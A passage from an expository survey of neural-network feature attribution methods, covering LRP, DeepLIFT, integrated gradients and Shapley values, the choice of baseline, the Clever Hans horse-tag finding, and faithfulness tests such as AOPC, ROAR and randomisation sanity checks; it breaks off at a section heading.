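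Changing only the reference can change the sign of x₁'s attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, traces many of their failures to unstated choices of this kind, such as the baseline or the propagation rule.

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a reference input by asking what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used an all-zero image, which matches the background. For DNA they used the typical frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that DeepSHAP turns this averaging over references into a general method.

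DNA also provided a test with known answers. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and planted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences containing both patterns. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in every layer added noise. The network could in principle have relied on something other than the planted patterns, although random letters offer few alternatives.

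### When the methods reduce to gradient×input

Ancona and colleagues found a common form for these methods. They proved that LRP with the ε rule is the input times a modified gradient. Backpropagation runs as usual, except that at each nonlinearity f it replaces the slope f′(z) with the ratio f(z)/z. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule multiplies the difference from the reference by another modified gradient, in which the replacement is

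(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

Here z̄ is the value of z in the reference run. For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ε-LRP therefore gives the same scores as gradient×input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, provided ε is small enough to ignore. If the network also has no biases, DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives the same scores too. The worked network meets both conditions, which is why (−1, 6) appears twice in the table.

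Outside these conditions, the methods give different results. A sigmoid f, an S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, outputs 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01, its slope is about 0.25, but f(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave meaningless maps for networks with sigmoids, concentrating the scores on a few features. DeepLIFT's results were usually close to those of integrated gradients, but it failed on networks that multiply activations together, where its scores no longer summed to the change in output.

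For an ordinary ReLU network, the basic LRP rule adds nothing to gradient×input and has the same problems with noise and saturation as gradients. The positive-only rule gives different maps, but largely because it ignores the upper layers. Of the modified backpropagation methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided this convergence. They attribute this to the way it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass. When they removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well.

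Both LRP and DeepLIFT also depend on a network's architecture, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Every new type of layer needs a rule. ResNets have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) divided relevance between the two branches according to the absolute size of their outputs. This restored conservation, but the maps still concentrated too much on irrelevant regions, so they rounded the scores to a few levels to even them out. Transformers later needed further rules for attention and normalisation.

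### The horse photographs

The best-known practical result of LRP came from comparing two classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of the image as statistics and classifies the summary. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, and both recognised horses in the test images with excellent accuracy.

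The neural network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source, and the Fisher vector classifier had learned to use it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the explanation by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs substantially lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score but hardly changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heat map, which was mainly useful for deciding where to edit.

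The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading his questioners' facial expressions, and failed when he couldn't see their faces.

Inspecting thousands of maps by hand takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes an LRP map for every image of a class and groups similar maps with a clustering algorithm, and a person then looks at the groups. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses it found four:

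- a horse and rider
- a source tag in an upright photograph
- a source tag in a wide photograph
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

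Some LRP rules barely respond to the upper layers, which could make such faults hard to find, but the Fisher vector classifier largely avoids this problem. In the scheme of Bach and colleagues, relevance passes through only three steps in this classifier, from the prediction to the summary statistics, then to the patches, then to the pixels, so there is no long product of matrices to converge.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests that, for deep networks, modified backpropagation maps show which input information the network used rather than a score for each input. Such maps would be enough to find a tag or a strip of padding, since both occupy a definite place in the image and a researcher can edit them to test their effect, but not to tell whether a region supported one class over another.

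## 2017–2022: Axioms and integrated gradients

By 2017 researchers could choose among gradient maps, guided backpropagation, several LRP rules and DeepLIFT, which often gave different scores for the same prediction. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan looked for a way to tell good methods from bad ones by experiment, but found fault with every experiment they could think of.

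One way to test an attribution method is to alter the highest-scored pixels and measure how far the target score falls. As with occlusion, though, the score could fall because the altered photograph looks unnatural. Another test is to measure how much of the attribution lies inside a box around the object, but the network may use the background. The map of a cabbage butterfly in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017), for instance, also marked the leaf. The paper concluded that such tests could not show whether a poor result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method.

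### From experiments to axioms

They decided instead to write down properties that any reasonable method should have, and to rule out methods that lack them. They called these properties axioms. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the main ones are:

- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ in only one feature and F gives them different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. A companion axiom, dummy, gives a score of zero to any feature that F does not depend on.
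- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal scores.

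Failing an axiom can disqualify a method, but satisfying the axioms doesn't show that the method is faithful. Wang and colleagues warn that a method could satisfy all of them and still produce no useful explanation.

The plain gradient violates the sensitivity axiom because of saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, but the gradient at the input is 0.

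### Integrating the gradient

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's own method, integrated gradients (IG), collects the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the photograph fades in as α increases. In the example above, the points on the line are x = 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by 2, the distance from the baseline to the input, gives x a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

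Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the output of F at the point α along the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. Sensitivity also follows, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for all the others, and the one that differs gets the entire change.

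The proof fails if F can jump. A step function has a slope of zero on both sides of the step, so the gradients miss the change completely. (Some recent language models, called mixture-of-experts models, can jump because they switch between subnetworks.)

Even continuity is not quite enough. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) point to Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point. Their corrected theorem requires a limit on how steep F can be and a gradient at almost every point on the line. Networks built from ReLUs and max-pooling have limited steepness but can still fail the gradient condition. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient where the two inputs are equal, and they are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

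In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

For the example function, the approximation gives 0.8 with 5 steps, 0.96 with 25 and 0.99 with 101. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel in the total.

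Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that saturation also occurs in a large image classifier. As a photograph faded in from the baseline, the network's output for the correct class rose quickly at small values of α and then hardly changed. IG avoids the flat part by collecting most of its score from the early, faint images, but the map therefore largely describes how the network responds to images unlike its training photographs.

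IG helped to find a fault in one network, and the fault could be confirmed from the network's design. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied IG to a chemistry model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. Atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond therefore contributed identically, whatever their neighbours were.

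### One function, two networks

Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so IG satisfies implementation invariance. To show that LRP and DeepLIFT do not, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan constructed two small networks:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, and in that case both networks output 0. They therefore compute the same function. At the input (3, 1) both output 1, and with a baseline of (0, 0) the scores are:

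| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, no relevance to biases | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

DeepLIFT's scores differ because the two networks subtract the 1 in different places. In A, the input to the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½, which halves the contributions of both features. In B, the last ReLU has a multiplier of 1, and only x₁ passes through an earlier ReLU that reduces the change. That ReLU's output rises by 2 when x₁ rises by 3, so x₁ gets a score of 2 and x₂ keeps its full −1.

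Whether LRP fails this test depends on the rule. If the rule assigns no relevance to biases, the scores differ between A and B. The basic rule assigns them some relevance and passes, because in a ReLU network its scores equal gradient×input. But those scores add up to 2 rather than 1, so the rule doesn't satisfy completeness.

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard negative signals, so in Network A they give x₂ a score of zero for every input, even though raising x₂ lowers the output at (3, 1).

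The argument for implementation invariance is that a network often has more weights than it needs, so two training runs could produce the same function with different weights. It would be odd if the explanation of a loan decision depended on which run the bank used. This argument is convincing if the aim is to explain the function, but less so if the aim is to explain how a particular network reaches its answer, because two networks can compute the same function by different steps.

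### The uniqueness claim

The straight line is only one path from the baseline to the input. A path method integrates the gradients along any chosen path, and the choice affects the scores. For F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), a path that raises x₁ first keeps the output at 0 until x₂ starts to rise, so x₁ gets a score of 0 and x₂ gets 1. The straight line gives each a score of ½.

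To justify IG, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They took the first claim from the economics of cost sharing, where F is the cost of a project, the features are the participants' demands and the scores are their shares of the cost. In that field, IG has been known since 1974 as the Aumann–Shapley method.

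Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, found that the economic theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as a feature increases, so its attributions have to allow negative scores. Once negative scores are allowed, attribution methods can also use paths that double back, which the theorem excludes.

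A path method can give x₁ a negative score for the product x₁x₂, even though raising x₁ never lowers the output. This happens if the path goes once around the unit square before finishing: x₁ up, x₂ up, x₁ down, x₂ down, x₁ up, x₂ up. The scores are then −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and this path method also satisfies the other three axioms.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. The result holds for smooth functions, and they extend it to common networks with ReLUs and max-pooling wherever the attributions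 exist. Many methods besides IG still qualify, because the paths can be weighted in any way.

The claim that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry also needed correcting. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, so it never violates symmetry. This disproves uniqueness, though they call the example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

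Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that other sets of axioms do single out IG. One of their results adds affine scale invariance, which requires that scores not depend on units, such as whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Among path methods whose paths never double back, only IG satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

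Another of their results singles out IG from a much wider class of methods, but it relies on proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when F depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. They concede that this looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a network. They also doubt that a single best method exists. That seems right, since many methods satisfy the axioms that people accept most readily, and the axioms that single out IG are easier to reject.

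### Shapley values

The main alternative to integrated gradients is the Shapley value, which also satisfies all the axioms listed above. In this setting, it averages the effect of switching a feature from its baseline value to its input value over every possible order of switching the features.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan compare integrated gradients (IG) with the Shapley value on F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along IG's straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so the output equals x₁, and IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley value switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect over both orders. The first switch changes nothing, because the other feature is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders,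 so each gets ½.

For the function min(x₁, x₂), with positive inputs and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients (IG) gives all the credit to the smaller input because it limits the output. The Shapley value splits the credit equally because the output would be 0 if either input were 0. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" calls the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. But IG's answer can change abruptly. If x₂ is 1 and x₁ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, IG moves the entire score from x₁ to x₂, while the Shapley value still splits it equally. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can be oversensitive to the input in networks with ReLUs or max functions, but not in networks whose gradient changes gradually.

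IG does better on other functions. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where the output is 216, Sundararajan and Najmi report in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that IG assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value assigns 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a more extreme example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2). IG gives x₁ a hundred times as much credit as x₂, while the Shapley value gives them equal credit because it is computed only from outputs with each feature either present or absent.

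The two methods are still closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine dividing each feature's change into many tiny steps and treating each step as a separate feature. For a smooth function, the Shapley values of these steps approach the IG scores as the steps get smaller.

For images, the amount of computation is a stronger argument than any of these examples. A 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so even one order requires 10,000 runs of the network. The runs also use patchworks of original and baseline pixels, which may be less like the network's training images than a dimmed photograph is.

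Versions of the Shapley value differ in how they handle a missing feature. The one above replaces it with its baseline value. In its formal definition, SHAP, a popular method from 2017, instead averages the model's output over data that match the input on the features still present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give credit to a feature the model does not use if it is correlated with features the model does use. When they tested it on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the other seven also received nonzero scores.

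### Choosing a baseline for images

A single baseline removes that ambiguity, but someone has to choose it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend an image that has a score near zero and contains no signal, and for object recognition they used a black one. A low score is not sufficient by itself. A photograph of a microscope, with changes too small to notice, can have a score of zero for "elephant", but the map would then contain traces of the microscope. (For text they used an embedding of all zeros.)

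A black baseline is a problem because the IG formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If a pixel is black in both the photograph and the baseline, this factor is zero, so the pixel gets zero attribution however much the network relies on it.

Suppose a network detects blackbirds from one pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1, using F(x) = ReLU(1 − x). A black pixel gives an output of 1. Its attribution is 0 with a black baseline and (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 with a white baseline. The advice to use a low-scoring baseline would rule out black here, because the black baseline also has an output of 1. But it might not rule out black for a real classifier, which could give an all-black image a low "blackbird" score and still rely on dark plumage in photographs.

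In Sturmfels and colleagues' example of a killer whale, the map for a black baseline left out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour would likewise leave out the parts that match it. They point out that this is partly intended, since a missing feature should not get credit. However, black does not always mean missing. Similarly, in their medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it would contribute nothing to a patient's predicted risk.

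Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives, each with its own weakness:

| Baseline | What replaces each pixel | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | the same fixed value | pixels of that colour always score zero |
| Maximum distance | the valid value furthest from the original | still contains much of the original image |
| Blurred copy | an average of nearby pixels | pixels similar to their neighbours score low |
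| Random noise | a random value | pixels that happen to match score low |
| Training images | pixels from other photographs | needs many samples |

A common remedy is to average the scores over several baselines. In the blackbird example, averaging the results for black and white gives the pixel a score of ½. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average over training examples, a method they call expected gradients:

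EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

Each sample combines a random training example x′ with a random position α between 0 and 1, which avoids computing a full integral for every baseline. The scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the training data, so the explanation compares the photograph with typical photographs instead of a blank one.

Erion and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of how well each method found the important features. Expected gradients scored higher than IG on 17 of them, but the margins were small. On the first measure, for example, expected gradients scored 3.73, IG 3.67 and plain gradients 0.10. Replacing plain gradients with IG improved the results far more here than averaging over baselines did.

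A test on altered handwritten digits gives a clearer reason to average over baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues used a dataset in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector missed it despite producing a more plausible picture of the digit. IG with a black baseline assigns no attribution to the corner of a 0, because that corner is the same color as the baseline.

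Sturmfels and colleagues nevertheless did not name a best baseline. Deletion tests could not identify one, because they also require choosing what replaces a removed pixel. The blurred baseline, for instance, did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

It may be better to treat the baseline as part of the question an attribution answers. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age would then get zero credit, and the scores would cover only what the applicant can change. The zero is useful here, although it is a defect in the killer whale's map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that studies should report the baseline and path along with the scores, and its checklist requires both.

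### Changing the path

Other researchers kept the baseline but changed the path from it to the image. On a straight path, every pixel brightens at the same rate, and the gradients can fluctuate and add noise to the map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) instead changes the pixels with the smallest current gradients first and leaves the important ones until later. Its maps had less noise outside the object. The method still satisfies symmetry, but its path depends on the network, so linearity no longer holds in general.

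*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews many other variants. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Some methods use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to keep the intermediate images close to real images. That addresses the objection to faint, unnatural images, but the scores then also depend on the generative model.

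*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) combines both approaches by averaging over baselines taken from the straight line. The scores then add up to F(x) minus the average output at those baselines. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with baselines spread evenly between 0 and 2, that average is 0.75, so x gets a score of 0.25 instead of 1. If a network's output saturates early along the line, most of the total score is lost.

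*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a path that follows assumed causal relations between the features. Completeness still holds without further conditions, but implementation invariance, symmetry and linearity hold only under conditions on the causal graph and the model used to estimate the path.

Most of these changes do not affect the scores of black pixels. If a pixel is black in both the baseline and the input, and the path is monotonic, the pixel stays black along the whole path and its score is zero.

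## 2015–2025: Tests of whether the maps reflect the model

Axioms can't show that a map is faithful, so researchers have tried to measure faithfulness in two ways. They damage the image to see whether the target score falls as the map predicts, and they damage the network to see whether the map changes.

### Deleting the highest-scored regions

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, worked out a deletion test for photographs. They divide a picture into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, rank the squares by their heat-map scores, and overwrite them in that order with random pixel values. After each step they run the network again. The faster the target score f falls, the better the map. They summarise the result as the average fall over L steps:

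AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k squares have been changed, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Suppose the score starts at 10. If it falls to 7, 5 and 4 as squares are changed in the order given by one map, the AOPC is (0 + 3 + 5 + 6)/4 = 3.5. If it falls to 9, 8 and 7 with another map's order, the AOPC is only 1.5.

Samek and colleagues took 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and overwrote 100 squares in each photograph, or 15.7% of the picture. LRP maps had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by DeconvNet maps and then gradient maps. Several of the researchers had also developed LRP, but the test doesn't use LRP's conservation rule. Gradient maps' poor result isn't very surprising, since a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and the test overwrites whole squares.

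On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the gradient ranking did worse than a random one. On photographs from MIT Places, the collection used to train the network, it beat the random ranking, at least over the first squares. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs were too unlike the training data for the gradients to be reliable.

The test has the same problem, because squares of static also make a photograph unlike the training data. As with occlusion, the score can fall even if the network has lost no evidence.

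### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so about 63 of the 76 lost percentage points came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from missing information.

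Their own test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore includes the retraining:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Repeat this five times and average.

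A better ranking should lead to lower accuracy. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues included a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the network. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 90% of the pixels are removed. Food-101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
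| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradients, IG and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at this level of removal. They were mostly worse at lower levels too, though guided backpropagation was slightly better than random when only the top 10% was removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. On Food-101, removal by its ranking left accuracy at 83.14%, almost as high as with intact photographs.

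The two methods that worked are variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each score before averaging over the noisy copies, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores instead of their average. The variance equals the average square minus the square of the average, so the two methods give nearly the same result where the average is near zero. Hooker and colleagues report that the average is often small.

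The sign of the scores explains part of the failure. The plain methods ranked pixels from most positive to most negative, so a pixel that strongly lowered the target score counted as the least important. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, without any averaging, the plain methods did slightly better than random. The finding that they did no better than random therefore applies to signed rankings. Even with squared scores, the plain methods did much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why. They did notice that removing pixels in the order given by the successful methods took out whole objects, while the other methods' rankings led to the removal of scattered pixels.

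### Objections to retraining

Retraining replaces the network under study with a new one. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore tests how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, rather than those of one model. For example, a faithful map of the husky classifier marks the snow. When the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the animals instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map scores poorly.

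Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a ranking. If accuracy doesn't fall, they argue, the reason may only be that other pixels carry the same information. To justify retraining, they built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. As these features were removed, accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

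This example also supports an objection to ROAR. All 16 features share a common source of noise, and the original linear model uses the 12 uninformative ones to estimate the noise and subtract it. In a smaller version of the problem, x₁ is signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and the best model is x₁ − x₂. The label can't be predicted from x₂ alone, but erasing x₂ ruins this model's output. The quick drop without retraining correctly showed that the model relied on the erased features, and the level curve with retraining correctly showed that the label could still be predicted without them.

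Song, Cha and Seo (2023) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR also favours blurry maps. They processed finished maps with operations that use neither the model nor the data. These operations cannot add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, did slightly better than a more detailed method, and smoothing the detailed maps closed most of the gap. One plausible reason is that removing the pixels marked by a precise map leaves a recognisable silhouette, from which the new network can still learn the class.

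Blur alone doesn't fully explain the results, since plain SmoothGrad also produces smoother maps and failed. On the same small pictures, removing up to 70% of the pixels, selected using IG or guided backpropagation, did not lower accuracy. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports that IG ranked features poorly on CIFAR-10 despite satisfying completeness and sensitivity, which supports the view that axioms can't replace tests.

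### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) kept the image fixed and compared the maps a method produces for a trained network and for one with random weights. If the maps are the same, they don't depend on anything the trained network has learned, and they are useless for finding its faults.

Their model randomisation test replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the input. For Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. At each step they compared the new map with the original one. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact.

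Adebayo and colleagues' data randomisation test examines networks trained on shuffled labels. They shuffled the labels of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothes), and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new pictures these networks did no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a method gives the same explanations for a model trained on random diagnoses as for one trained on real ones, those explanations can't be about the link between scan and diagnosis.

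| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | map changes but still covers most of the digit |
| IG, gradient×input | outline stays, signs change | outline stays, signs change |

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly built from it.

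Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that needs no training. To see how edges could arise, they analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at every position and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In an evenly coloured area, the nearby ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient differs. Edges therefore stand out even if the filter is random. In a deep network, the plain gradient mixes many such patterns and changes with the weights, so this can only be part of the explanation.

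### Why the outline survives in integrated gradients

The mixed result for IG follows from its formula, in which every score is a product:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average gradient along the path)

Randomising the network changes only the average gradient. The difference between the image and the baseline stays the same. Take five pixels of a digit with brightness 0, 0, 0.9, 1 and 0, and a black baseline:

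| | Average gradient | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2, −1, 1, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0.9, 3, 0 |
| Random network | −1, 2, −2, 1, −3 | 0, 0, −1.8, 1, 0 |

The gradients have little in common, but both sets of scores are zero on the background and nonzero on the stroke, so both maps show the digit when plotted as absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying images by random vectors instead of gradients, and found that the image dominated the result, especially when most of it was blank. The effect is weaker in photographs because few pixels match the baseline exactly, but on Inception v3 the shape of a bird still showed after they randomised several blocks of layers.

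Whether IG passes depends on how the maps are compared. The rank correlation between the original and the new map stayed high for absolute values, but for signed scores it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Sundararajan and Taly made this point earlier in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of Adebayo and colleagues' work. They also printed the sum of the scores under each map, which approximates the difference in logit between the digit and the black image. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map for display, which hides that total.

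The test shows that a person looking at an IG map can't tell from the visible outline whether the network has learned anything, because the outline comes from the picture. This doesn't mean that IG ignores the network.

### Whether the test depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images could have caused the failures. Because an MNIST image contains only a digit, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. If the two maps look alike, the method is not necessarily at fault.

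They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a map of everything in the picture:

- Half of the digits lose their lower half, and the network has to tell whole digits from cut ones.
- Some pictures contain a rectangle or a circle next to the digit. One network learns to name the digit and another to recognise the added shape.
- Each picture joins two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label.

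In every task, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and the random network. When the picture contained two objects, the trained network's map marked the right one. Plain gradients did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes more generally that a failed check applies to a combination of method, network and task.

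Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, although they knew the right answer. Their tasks also did not test an older complaint about guided backpropagation. In the Grad-CAM study, the method failed with crowd workers when it had to explain two different classes for the same network and picture, but each of Yona and Greenfeld's networks had only one relevant object to find.

### Whether the test rewards noise

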